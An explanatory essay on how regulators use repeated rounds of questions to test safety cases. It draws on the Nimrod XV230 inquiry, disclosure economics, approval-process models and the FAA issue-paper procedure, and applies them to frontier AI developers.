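# How regulators can obtain adequate safety cases from AI developers through repeated questioning

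## What is a safety case, and why would a regulator question it more than once?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company that builds the system usually writes it, and a regulator or another reviewer studies it before the system goes into service. The practice developed in Britain in response to a series of disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, car, medical device and defence companies now write safety cases too.

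Regulators rarely decide whether to accept a safety case on a first reading. They send written questions, the developer answers, and the answers often prompt more questions. One request together with its answer is a question round. A deficiency is a stated gap that the developer must fix before the regulator will accept the case. Closure is the regulator's recorded decision that an answer is sufficient, along with the evidence for that decision. The paperwork differs between fields. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, records disputed questions in documents called issue papers. But regulators need repeated rounds because of how people build safety cases and who builds them.

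### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim is a statement about the system, such as "this reactor can shut down safely after an earthquake". The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Without it, the reader must guess what the test results prove. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case must justify a conclusion about outcomes, that the risk is acceptable, and that a checklist of good practices does not do this.

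Their paper, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sketches a safety case for a frontier AI system, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. The developer in the sketch wants to open its model to anyone with a free online account. It claims that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which it defines as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. It argues that the model lacks the capabilities to cause such harm even if it tried. To support this, the developer lists dangerous capabilities as red lines and argues that the model crosses none of them. Its evidence is its own test report, a report by outside "red-teamers" (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses), the expert consultation behind the red lines, and a forecast of how far later improvements might raise the model's abilities. Buhl and colleagues offer the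 sketch only as an illustration and do not suggest that such a case would be good enough.

Being precise about what the developer is claiming does more to make a safety case adequate than adding numbers and documents. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin pump, with the top claim "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Nobody can test that claim until the developer has defined its terms. A design document identifies the pump, and the treatment guidelines define routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the developer has reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a standard British test. A hazard log then lists the hazards: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. A reviewer can now see what the case covers and what it leaves out, and can ask about a fourth hazard if one is missing from the log.

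The evidence must also bear on the claim. A model's poor marks in a written chemistry exam, for example, would be weak evidence that it cannot coach a novice through laboratory work, however carefully the developer ran the exam. An adequate case must also include any remaining doubts. Hawkins, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, explains that safety arguments are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes the claim more probable without proving it. Toulmin's scheme from the 1950s therefore includes qualifiers, which express how strongly the claim holds, and rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which it fails. If a safety case contains neither, the people who wrote it probably did not look for them.

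In safety engineering, a defeater is a specific reason why a step in the argument might be wrong. Some defeaters attack the claim itself. If the developer claims that a certain failure cannot happen, a record of that failure happening before rebuts the claim. Others undercut the link between evidence and claim, and these are easier to miss. Suppose the AI developer reports low scores on tests of hacking ability, and a reviewer finds that the testers gave the model poor instructions and no tools. The scores are still accurate, and the model may still be harmless, but the scores no longer give much reason to think so. The developer then has to show that the objection fails, change the system or the case, or record the doubt as unresolved.

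Many of the useful questions a regulator can ask are defeaters phrased as questions. The simplest reason for a second round is that each answer is a new claim with new evidence, which may have defeaters of its own. If the developer replies that it repeated the tests with better tools, the regulator will want to know who chose the tools and when the testers stopped trying. Hawkins has the developer do something similar while writing the case, looking for challenges to each layer of argument before going on to the next. Another reason to ask again is that systems change. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, and expires once that much improvement has occurred.

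### Why the first version tends to be weak

The developer has far more information and expertise about the system than the regulator does. Buhl and colleagues give this as a reason to make developers write the case, and note that some of what developers know is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. It also means that a regulator reading a first submission cannot easily tell what is missing. The developer also wants approval, and each weakness it volunteers may delay that approval.

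A further problem, even for scrupulous authors, is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for a conclusion already reached and overlook what contradicts it. The bias is worse when engineers start the safety case after the product is finished, because they are then under pressure to show that it is safe and can no longer change much if it is not. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

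The standard example is Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire in the air over Afghanistan soon after refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably reached a very hot pipe in a bay that the crew could not get to. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry, which the government published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Much of the review concerns a safety case that the aircraft already had before the fire.

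Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of that case and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, which a training firm reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the hot pipe, Hazard H73, was among them. The summary also says that at the handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The Ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed the work off without reading any of them. Haddon-Cave (2017), *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, says the sign-off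 happened "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". A shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, contributed to these failures.

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review as saying that the Ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". At the handover, asking how many hazards were still open, and which, would have exposed the state of the case. A few months later that might not have been enough, because the Ministry's team went on to deal with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable", so a list of open hazards could have looked reassuring. To find the fault, a reviewer would have had to ask a second time, about the grounds for the rating: what kept fuel away from the pipe, and what would put out a fire in a bay with no suppression system?

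Haddon-Cave concluded that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss. That judgement cannot be tested, but it is more plausible here than for most accidents because the fatal hazard had already been listed. The Nimrod is still an extreme example. The Ministry bought and operated the aircraft, helped write the safety case and then judged it, so its position was quite different from that of an independent regulator reviewing an applicant's case.

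### Leveson's criticism and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, thinks the method itself is a problem, as well as its abuse. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses "safety case" only for an argument for why a system is safe, and she argues that telling people to produce such an argument invites confirmation bias. She prefers regulation that prescribes the process. In the thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), on a mailing list for safety engineers, she wrote that a company that must carry out a prescribed analysis does not get to select what it tells the regulator. She added that regulators able to evaluate safety arguments are hard to find, and that the US government was not going to pay for enough of them. In her experience, some of the American companies pressing for safety cases hoped to escape the strict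 procedures that already bound them.

Les Chambers, an engineer on the same list who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied that every regime has this weakness, because the developer always makes the claims and picks the evidence for them. A company can hold the prescribed review and document it thoroughly, and the review can still be useless. This seems right, but it shows only that prescription is imperfect too.

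In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014), Peter Wilkinson, who regulated North Sea oil platforms after Piper Alpha, accepts the point about confirmation bias and says it is exactly why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator. He criticizes Leveson for relying so heavily on the Nimrod and for asserting without a source that offshore oil and other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Hawkins proposes a complementary remedy in which the people writing a safety case must search for challenges as they write, and independent reviewers then examine it, several times if necessary.

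Both remedies depend on a challenger who is good enough, so Leveson's practical objection still applies. Wilkinson partly concedes this when he says that British and Australian regulators seem to have had higher status and salaries than American ones. Leveson and Wilkinson agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests, since neither would put much trust in a safety case that nobody had challenged.

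Data will not settle the argument soon, because major accidents are rare, companies seldom publish their safety cases, and nobody runs the same project twice with different methods. *Safety Cases* (2020), by the University of York safety-case researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection and the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. However, Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British offshore rules improved the identification and control of hazards. The review reported that some companies had never before thought about their operations in so structured a way. These findings concern how companies identify and manage hazards, so they are only indirect evidence about accidents.

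### Safety cases for AI

Frontier AI developers adopted safety cases late. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research agenda. Its researchers have since published templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made safety cases part of their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks, and outside reviewers have begun to question real examples.

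Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists from the older industries, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases borrow the name but leave out much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, the case begins with the design and continues until the owner scraps the machine. AI developers mostly make their case at release, using tests of a finished model. The three argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made particular decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and that tests before release are one step among many. They also find a gap in the cyberattack template, where a claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

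The criticism is fair for most of the published work, although Buhl and colleagues do mention cases that start before development and change with the system, and Feakins and colleagues themselves credit the AI researchers with rigorous testing. If a developer's case begins with the finished model, the regulator will have to ask how the developer chose its training data and which hazards it considered and dismissed during development.

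### Regulators with an approval gate and regulators without one

How much those questions achieve depends on what happens if the developer answers badly. Some regulators have an approval gate, a rule that nobody may sell or use the product until the regulator agrees. Buhl and colleagues cite nuclear power, petrochemical installations and railways as industries where the regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a licence. They also describe weaker arrangements for AI. A government could require developers to submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to penalise them or restrict release. Or it could leave the safety case unexamined until something went wrong, and then use it to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

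If a product needs a regulator's approval before release, a vague answer delays the applicant, because the regulator can ask again while the product waits. If no approval is needed, the product may already be in use while the regulator asks its questions, so delay does the developer little harm and the public bears the risk in the meantime. The regulator can still demand documents and may be able to impose fines, but it generally has to show that the developer broke a rule, whereas a regulator with approval power can withhold approval because it is unconvinced.

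A gate does not guarantee a good review. Buhl and colleagues warn that judging a safety case takes a lot of skilled labour and leaves room for favours, and that inadequate cases will sometimes pass. A formal sign-off is also not necessarily a gate. The Nimrod's safety case had one, but the fleet was in service before and during the work on the case, and no aircraft had to be grounded because of an unresolved hazard.

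## When does asking again get more information, and when does it only teach the developer what to say?

A regulator that can refuse approval still has to judge a product largely on what the developer shows it. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly between buyers and sellers. Their models give fairly definite conditions under which asking again produces new information.

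### Why silence can count against the developer

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers read every vague statement as the worst case it allows, so the seller does best to state the true number. Economists call this result unravelling.

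*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion for regulators as well as shoppers. In its "persuasion games", a salesman or a regulated firm chooses which data to give a decision-maker. If the decision-maker can detect any withholding, they should be extremely sceptical and assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is then to disclose everything.

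Suppose a developer reports results for four of the five hazards in its safety case. A sceptical regulator treats the fifth as a failure until it sees evidence otherwise, so a developer with a good fifth result will produce it quickly. Asking again works here because it puts the omission on record and makes continued silence count against the developer.

The conditions are demanding, however, because the law must punish false statements and someone must be able to check true ones easily. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can verify because "best" has no agreed meaning. A developer's statement that it takes safety seriously is like the doctor's claim, so asking for it again gives the regulator no new information.

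The regulator must also be sceptical in practice, and people in that role often do not behave as the theory predicts. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which one player could manipulate the choice of a research sample to win another player's approval. The players doing the research behaved as predicted and always gained from being able to manipulate, but the evaluators departed significantly from the prediction. QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod work without reading the reports, is a much more extreme case.

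### When the regulator does not know whether the evidence exists

Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but a regulator often does not know whether a developer has run a particular test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the business. Later writers took up his explanation that outsiders cannot tell whether the manager has the information at all. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple version, in which a seller tests his product and the test is sometimes inconclusive. He discloses a good result. If the result is bad, he stays silent, and buyers cannot distinguish him from a seller whose test was inconclusive.

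Suppose that 100 developers apply for approval and half of their products are unsafe. Sixty have run a decisive test, which 30 products passed and 30 failed, and the other 40 have no result. The 30 developers whose products passed disclose their results, and the other 70 stay silent. The silent group includes the 30 products that failed and about 20 unsafe products among the 40 without a result, so about 50 of the 70, or 71%, are unsafe. This is higher than the 50% among all applicants, but a developer that knows its product failed still looks better if it stays silent, because disclosing the result would show that the product is unsafe.

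If the regulator asks each silent developer whether it ran the test, and lying is a serious offence, the 30 developers that failed can no longer pass as developers that never ran it. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found the same effect in a model of investors. Firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether a firm has received information. A regulator should therefore ask separately whether the evidence exists and what it shows. The first question should cover tests that the developer abandoned or considers inconclusive.

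Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to release one piece of news must also consider what he may learn and release later. A developer that expects a better result next month may likewise hold back today's, so the regulator needs the date of each result as well as its content.

Independent evidence usually helps, but not always. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, informed parties may reveal less if the receiver has better outside information, and the receiver can end up worse off. This does not happen in the paper's model when concealment is costly instead. A regulator that builds its own testing team would be wise to penalize concealment too.

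### Who chooses what the regulator checks

Safety cases can run to thousands of pages, so even a regulator with full access must choose what to examine. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's many facts. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer should assume the rest are no better than the worst of those shown.

Suppose a safety case rests on 20 assumptions, two of them unsupported, and the regulator can examine five per round. If the developer picks the five, it can offer only sound ones for three rounds. The regulator would first see the two unsupported ones in the fourth round, when only five assumptions remain.

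If the regulator picks at random each round from the assumptions it has not yet examined, it misses both flaws in the first round only if both are among the 15 assumptions left out. The chance that the first flaw is among them is 15/20, and if it is, the chance that the second is too is 14/19. The chance of missing both is therefore (15/20) × (14/19), or 55%, and the chance of finding at least one is 45%. After two rounds, ten assumptions remain. The chance that both flaws are among them is (10/20) × (9/19), or 24%, so the chance of having found at least one is 76%.

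| Rounds completed | Flaws found if the developer picks | Chance of at least one flaw if the regulator picks at random | Chance of both flaws if the regulator picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 55% |
| 4 | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The last column gives the regulator a reason to keep asking after it finds the first flaw. After two rounds, it has probably found at least one of the two flaws, but probably not both.

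These figures assume that reviewers recognise every unsupported assumption they examine. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding at least one flaw drops to 24% after one round and 44% after two, so two rounds by these reviewers are about as likely to find a flaw as one round by reviewers who miss nothing. The figures also assume that the list of 20 is complete. The developer wrote the list, so sampling from it cannot reveal an assumption the developer never noticed making.

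In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) work out what a listener should do when he can check only one fact. In one example, an employer wants to hire a candidate only if she did well in both of her previous jobs, but he has time to call only one of her former employers. Suppose the four combinations of good and bad performance are equally likely. If the candidate chooses whom he calls, everyone who did well in at least one job gets hired, and the employer decides wrongly in two cases out of four. If he tosses a coin to choose, candidates who did well in only one job get hired half the time, and the error rate falls to one in four. Glazer and Rubinstein's analysis implies that no other rule does better.

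Letting the candidate choose what gets checked sometimes works better than choosing at random. In another of their examples, a candidate has two scores, each between 0 and 1, and deserves acceptance if they add up to at least 1. Checking one at random leads to the wrong decision a quarter of the time. Letting the candidate pick the score, and accepting only if it is at least two-thirds, reduces that to a sixth. This works because a high score can make up for a low one. Safety assumptions seldom compensate for each other. If an argument needs all 20 of its assumptions, strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another, so the developer should not choose which one the regulator checks.

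A third example combines the two approaches. The candidate needs at least two good marks out of three. The listener asks her to name two good ones, then checks one of those at random. He decides wrongly in 3 cases out of 16, compared with 4 out of 16 under the best non-random rule. Her answer narrows the marks he might check to two, and because he chooses between them at random, she can't know in advance which one has to be good.

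Over several rounds, answers can guide questions much further than in these one-check examples. Suppose the first five assumptions include one of the two flaws. Fifteen remain, and five more drawn at random will include the second flaw one time in three. But the developer's answer may explain why the flawed assumption was unsupported, for example because it came from a simulation that nobody had compared with reality. If five of the remaining assumptions depend on the same simulation, the regulator should examine those next. Suppose there is an even chance that the second flaw has the same cause, and that otherwise it could be anywhere among the 15. The targeted round then finds it with a probability of 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3), or two-thirds, which is twice the probability for a random draw.

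This advantage depends on the developer's explanations being honest. A developer that knows its answers influence the next round of questions can answer in ways that direct the regulator away from weaknesses in its safety case, so a prudent regulator chooses some questions in each round at random.

### Who pays for another round

The discussion so far has ignored the cost of extra questions. In practice, each may require months of testing, which the developer usually pays for. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models approval as an optimal stopping problem, in which a regulator that is still learning about a product must decide when to stop waiting and approve it. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) adds a firm that chooses in each period whether to submit the product, run another experiment in public view, or withdraw. The firm knows more than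 the regulator about the product's prospects and is content with a lower standard.

Suppose the regulator wants a product with an expected quality of at least 32 out of 100. The firm knows whether its product is a 30 or a 20, but the regulator sees only that an experiment succeeded. One success raises the estimate to about 36 for the stronger product and 27 for the weaker. If the regulator approves every such application, the weaker firms will all apply, and if it refuses every one, it loses good products. Unless strong products are common enough to justify approving everything, the regulator in the model refuses just enough applications to make the weaker firm indifferent about applying. The average approved product is then often exactly at the regulator's minimum, with some below it. Carpenter and Ting conclude that the regulator can deter the worst applications but cannot screen out products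 that are just below standard.

A long record of testing can be a good or a bad sign. When experiments are expensive, a firm that persists probably believes in its product. When they are cheap, the regulator should wonder why the firm did not apply earlier. Carpenter and Ting tested these predictions of their model on drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among large companies with long development times, the more experienced ones had fewer approved drugs that another developed country later withdrew, as the model predicts. The model predicts the opposite for short development times, but support for that was mixed. The data are observational and the measures of cost are rough. Carpenter and Ting also left requests for additional testing out of their model.

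*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) does include such requests. In its model, everyone sees the research results and updates the probability that the product is good. The developer pays for the research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains if it approves a good product and loses if it approves a bad one. If the loss is nine times the gain, the regulator breaks even on approving a product that has a 90% probability of being good, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9.

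Suppose first that the developer may apply only once and the regulator must then say yes or no. The developer researches until the probability reaches 90%, then applies and gets approval. It stops researching there because it values evidence only for persuading the regulator. If results go badly, it gives up at some lower probability where further research no longer seems worth the money.

Suppose the regulator can ask for more evidence. At 90%, approval is worth exactly zero to the regulator and somebody else pays for the research, so it loses nothing by waiting and holds out for a higher figure. Approved products then have stronger evidence behind them, as advocates of repeated questioning expect. But the higher threshold also makes the developer give up sooner when early results disappoint, so some good products with unlucky early results never get the further tests that would have shown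 they were good. After a refusal, a developer resubmits only if its chance of eventually meeting the threshold is worth the cost of the extra work. The FDA's records of resubmitted drug applications give some idea of how often that happens.

The regulator can do better by committing in advance to a fixed standard somewhat lower than the one it would hold out for if it could keep asking. It loses almost nothing by lowering the standard slightly from its preferred level, and it gains more from the developer's greater persistence. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides prefer this to open-ended requests.

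In the model, if research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, society can be better off when the developer gets a single application and the regulator cannot ask for more. This is because the regulator ignores both the cost of research and the developer's gains from approval, so it asks for too much. How far this applies outside drug regulation depends on how large those costs are compared with the possible harm. The model also makes a favorable assumption about developers, that they cannot hide a bad result.

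The model also assumes that a developer needs approval to sell its product, so a developer that gives up has to abandon the product.

### How a developer can improve its answers without improving its product

In these models, a developer can strengthen its case only by doing more research, and that research is informative. Real developers can also use each round to learn what the regulator will accept.

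A candidate who knows nothing about a subject and guesses every answer on a true-or-false exam with 100 questions will score about 50. If the examiner lets him resit the same paper as often as he likes and tells him only his total mark, he can change one answer each time, keeping the change if the mark goes up and reversing it if the mark goes down. After 20 resits he knows 20 answers and can expect about 60 marks. After 100 he gets full marks, but he would still score about 50 on a new paper.

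Data scientists call this problem overfitting to a holdout set, which is data they keep aside to check a model after building it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that analysts choose new hypotheses after seeing earlier results, so repeatedly using the same holdout set can easily produce a model that fits that set and little else. This can happen without anyone cheating, as long as each attempt depends on the score of the last.

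They also give an algorithm that can check a large number of such hypotheses against one holdout set and provably avoid overfitting. Their work draws on differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much any answer reveals about a single record, typically by adding random noise. According to *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the data that its efficient method needs grows with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions would take roughly ten times as much data. No efficient method can do much better if the questions may be of any kind.

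If a regulator keeps asking the same questions, a developer can learn to answer them without improving the rest of its safety case, much as a model can overfit to a reused holdout set. If the regulator in the earlier example examines the same five assumptions in both rounds, the developer will work on its answers about those five, and the chance of finding a flaw will stay at 45%. Examining five different assumptions in the second round would raise it to 76%. Consultants and former regulators can also tell other applicants what to expect, until the whole industry knows which five assumptions to prepare.

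A developer can cause a similar problem by repeating its own tests. Suppose an unsafe system has a one-in-ten chance of passing a test by luck. If the developer runs the test seven times and submits the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, so the regulator needs to know how many times the developer ran the test.

The comparison with data analysis is limited because a developer may answer a deficiency by fixing the fault, whereas an exam candidate who adjusts his guesses learns nothing about the subject. If the regulator's questions cover everything that matters, fitting the answers to them is the same as making the product safe. The danger comes from anything the regulator cares about but doesn't ask about.

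Reviewers can use new examples to check whether a developer has fixed a problem or only taught its model the old ones. Suppose they give the developer 50 dangerous requests that its model wrongly obeys, and the developer reports that it has corrected the problem. The reviewers should retry those 50 and then try 50 new requests of the same kind. If the model refuses 49 of the old requests and 48 of the new, the correction is probably real. If it refuses 49 of the old and 30 of the new, the developer has mostly taught it the examples. Reviewers can test documents the same way, by asking a related question that the developer has not seen. A developer that has only rewritten a paragraph, without reanalysing the hazard, will struggle to answer it.

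Fresh samples are therefore the main remedy. The regulator should hold back some checks until the developer says its case is final, and should not reveal in advance which assumptions or test items these checks will cover. This is compatible with Henry and Ottaviani's advice to announce a standard and stick to it, because their standard concerns how strong the evidence must be overall. A regulator can publish that standard while keeping its choice of test items secret.

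Regulators will find it harder to decide how much to tell a developer that has failed. A precise account of what went wrong helps an honest company fix the fault, but it also helps a cynical one improve its answer without fixing anything. Vague feedback reveals less, but an honest company may then spend months on the wrong problem. A reasonable compromise is to explain the deficiency fully and then judge the correction on material the developer has not seen. This uses up test items quickly, so a regulator that expects many rounds needs a large supply or a way to make more.

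## How does an FAA issue paper settle a disputed safety question?

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues once the applicant has shown that the design meets the regulations. The certificate covers the drawings and specifications, the materials and manufacturing processes, and the operating limits. Federal law also lets the FAA require any test that it considers necessary for safety.

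Early in a project, the FAA settles the certification basis, which is the list of regulations the design must meet. For each regulation, the applicant proposes a method of compliance, meaning the tests, analyses or inspections that will show the design meets it. Most of this is routine, but when a regulation does not fit the design, or the two sides disagree about what would count as proof, the FAA opens an issue paper. The paper records the question, both positions and the decision. *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers and Development of Equivalent Levels* (2014), which the FAA numbers Order 8110.112A, sets out the rules for FAA staff, and Advisory Circular 20-166A, *Issue Paper Process* (2014), explains the procedure to applicants.

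The FAA started writing issue papers because its staff had been handling these questions in conversation and by letter. The FAA explains that, with no formal way to coordinate the answers, many unresolved issues came to light only late in a project. It gives no figures for the harm this did, but the harm is easy to imagine. Changing an engine mount costs little while the mount is a drawing, but a lot once a factory has tooled up to make it, and by then managers are under pressure to deliver on time.

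### What the FAA writes issue papers about

The most common kind of issue paper concerns a method of compliance. One may be needed when an applicant proposes a new test, or when the FAA doubts that a familiar test is enough to show that an unusual design complies. If the method follows published guidance, no paper is needed. The FAA also considers the applicant's experience, so a matter that is routine for an established manufacturer may get an issue paper when a newcomer raises it.

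When a design is so unusual that no existing regulation deals adequately with its hazards, the FAA writes a special condition, a rule for that one project, as it did for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. A special condition may require only what is needed to match the level of safety that the existing regulations intended. The FAA must publish the proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and bases the published text on the wording in the issue paper. Staff must follow this process even if the applicant says that it already complies or will do so voluntarily, so an informal promise becomes a requirement with exact wording.

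In other cases a suitable regulation exists but the applicant cannot meet it literally. The applicant can ask for a finding of equivalent level of safety because other features make up for the shortfall, and must supply supporting data. The issue paper records the argument. A separate memorandum, which is close to a miniature safety case, then identifies the regulation, describes the compensating features, and explains why the result is as safe as the regulation intended. The FAA publishes the memorandum and lists its number in the certificate's data sheet, so that people who later modify the aircraft can find out which features they must preserve.

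The FAA also uses issue papers for potentially unsafe features, technology that would set a national precedent, new interpretations of old regulations, and hazards that nobody understood when the regulation was written. Its examples of such hazards include microbursts (sudden violent downdraughts), supercooled water droplets and ozone in the cabin. Some issue papers don't record a dispute, such as the standard ones each project has for its certification basis and for the checklist that pairs every regulation with a method of compliance.

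### One question from stage 1 to stage 4

An issue paper has four stages. FAA engineers on the project, the project manager or the agency's policy staff can propose an issue paper at any time before final certification. The FAA encourages applicants to raise difficult questions early, but its own staff decide whether a question gets a paper. The Order illustrates the format with a sample paper about an invented aircraft, the Model XYZ of the Generic Aircraft Company.

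Stage 1 sets out the issue and its background. The statement must be factual, free of inflammatory language and clear to everyone concerned. In the sample, the regulation requires engine mounts in or near a fire zone to be fireproof or shielded from fire, and the FAA defines "fireproof" as "equivalent to steel". The Model XYZ's mounts are made of titanium, which may not carry loads as well as steel when very hot. Some other structural parts are made of rubber-like materials.

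Earlier projects generally relied on a 1961 FAA document, which said that a component must carry its loads and do its job for 15 minutes in a flame of 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit. People disagree because those criteria were loose enough to interpret in different ways, and more recent guidance on engine fires did not explain how to comply with this particular regulation. By the time of the sample paper, the controversy had already delayed the project.

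At stage 2 the FAA adds its own position. Most papers reach the applicant at this stage, because the FAA sends out a bare stage 1 paper only when a controversial or urgent issue needs immediate notice. The position must tell the applicant what to do without dictating the design, so the sample does not order the company to use steel. The main requirements are:

- The company must expose the structure to a flame of 2,000 degrees, plus or minus 50, for 15 minutes, while applying loads appropriate to a fire.
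- For at least the first five minutes, the structure must support limit loads, the highest loads expected in service, unless the company can work out the expected loads more rationally.
- For the remaining ten minutes, the company may assume that the engine is off. The structure must then support a different set of loads, which the FAA takes from its guidance on flight after sudden damage.
- The company may count on backup structure only if it shows that no foreseeable fire could weaken it.

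The issue paper defines "equivalent to steel" in terms of a temperature, a duration and a set of loads. If the company answered that titanium mounts had a good record on other aircraft, anyone reading the paper could see that it had not answered the question. Under the second requirement, the FAA's default applies if the company offers no estimate of the loads, so the company gains nothing by staying vague about them.

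The two sides could still argue about which loads are "appropriate" and which fires are "foreseeable". The sample also allows "validated analyses" of temperature and strength without specifying what the company must compare its calculations with.

At stage 3 the applicant responds by letter. The FAA copies the response into the paper, usually word for word, and cites the letter's number and date. If the applicant chooses not to respond, the FAA records that too. The sample leaves the applicant's position and the conclusion blank, but suppose the company accepts the flame and the 15 minutes and wants to heat the mount without load, then calculate its strength from the measured temperatures. The FAA asked for loads during the test, but it also said that it would accept validated analyses. The only remaining dispute is whether this calculation is good enough, and the FAA can ask how well the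 same method predicted the failure of a titanium part in an actual fire test under load.

The FAA can clarify its position in reply by adding a new dated statement and leaving the original intact. The applicant's revised answer is added in the same way. Stage 3 can therefore include several rounds of questions, which a reader can follow in order. However, if either side significantly changes its position, staff keep only the latest version and note where to find the old one. The FAA does this to avoid confusion, but it makes concessions harder to see. Someone reading the finished paper might not realise that the FAA had first insisted on a loaded test, and would have to search the project file to learn why it dropped that demand.

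Stage 4, the conclusion, contains the final requirements. Before writing it, the FAA must let the applicant comment on the FAA's whole position, including any revisions, and must try to reach agreement. In the invented dispute, the FAA might accept the calculation provided it correctly predicted the results of one loaded test. The paper also sets a deadline. In the sample, the company must submit its data and get them approved before the FAA authorises its own official inspections and flight tests.

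The FAA then marks the paper "closed", which means that the requirement is final. The project team must still check whether the applicant's mounts meet it. The issue paper therefore settles what would count as a sufficient answer, ideally before anyone knows the test results. This makes it harder for an applicant with a disappointing result to argue for a weaker test, or for a nervous official to demand a tougher one. Henry and Ottaviani recommend a similar advance commitment.

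The FAA must close every issue paper before it grants the certificate, and it withholds approval if the applicant does not meet the paper's conclusion. Even an unnecessary paper needs a stage 4 entry saying that the FAA has withdrawn it, so staff cannot drop a question without leaving a record.

### Who decides when people disagree

The staff who work with the applicant draft the issue paper, but a manager from the policy staff must sign it at every stage that goes to the applicant. The Order calls the responsible office the accountable directorate. After a reorganisation, that role passed to the Policy and Standards Division, according to the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Organizational Realignment and Refinement References* (2023). The policy staff compare each paper with similar ones from other projects, which makes it harder for one company to negotiate an easier standard than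 its competitors got. Manufacturers with authority to make certain approvals on the FAA's behalf may not approve issue papers, and must provide a company position when the FAA asks for one.

If FAA officials disagree among themselves, the manager of the local certification office or the policy managers decide, after considering the views of everyone affected. The applicant can request a formal meeting, but the chairman of the FAA's project board decides whether to hold it. If the FAA and the applicant cannot agree, the FAA writes the conclusion itself and does not need the applicant's consent.

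After that, the applicant may keep arguing only if it has new information or a new proposal. The FAA's reply must cite the stage and date of the paper, and say either that the new material justifies reconsidering the paper's conclusion or that the conclusion stands as written. The FAA does not spell out the reason for this rule, but without it a company with a large staff could keep repeating an argument until the FAA official gave in or changed jobs. The rule also protects the applicant, because the FAA cannot ignore a new test result. A closed paper can be reopened if a new issue emerges, or if the applicant asks and both FAA offices agree.

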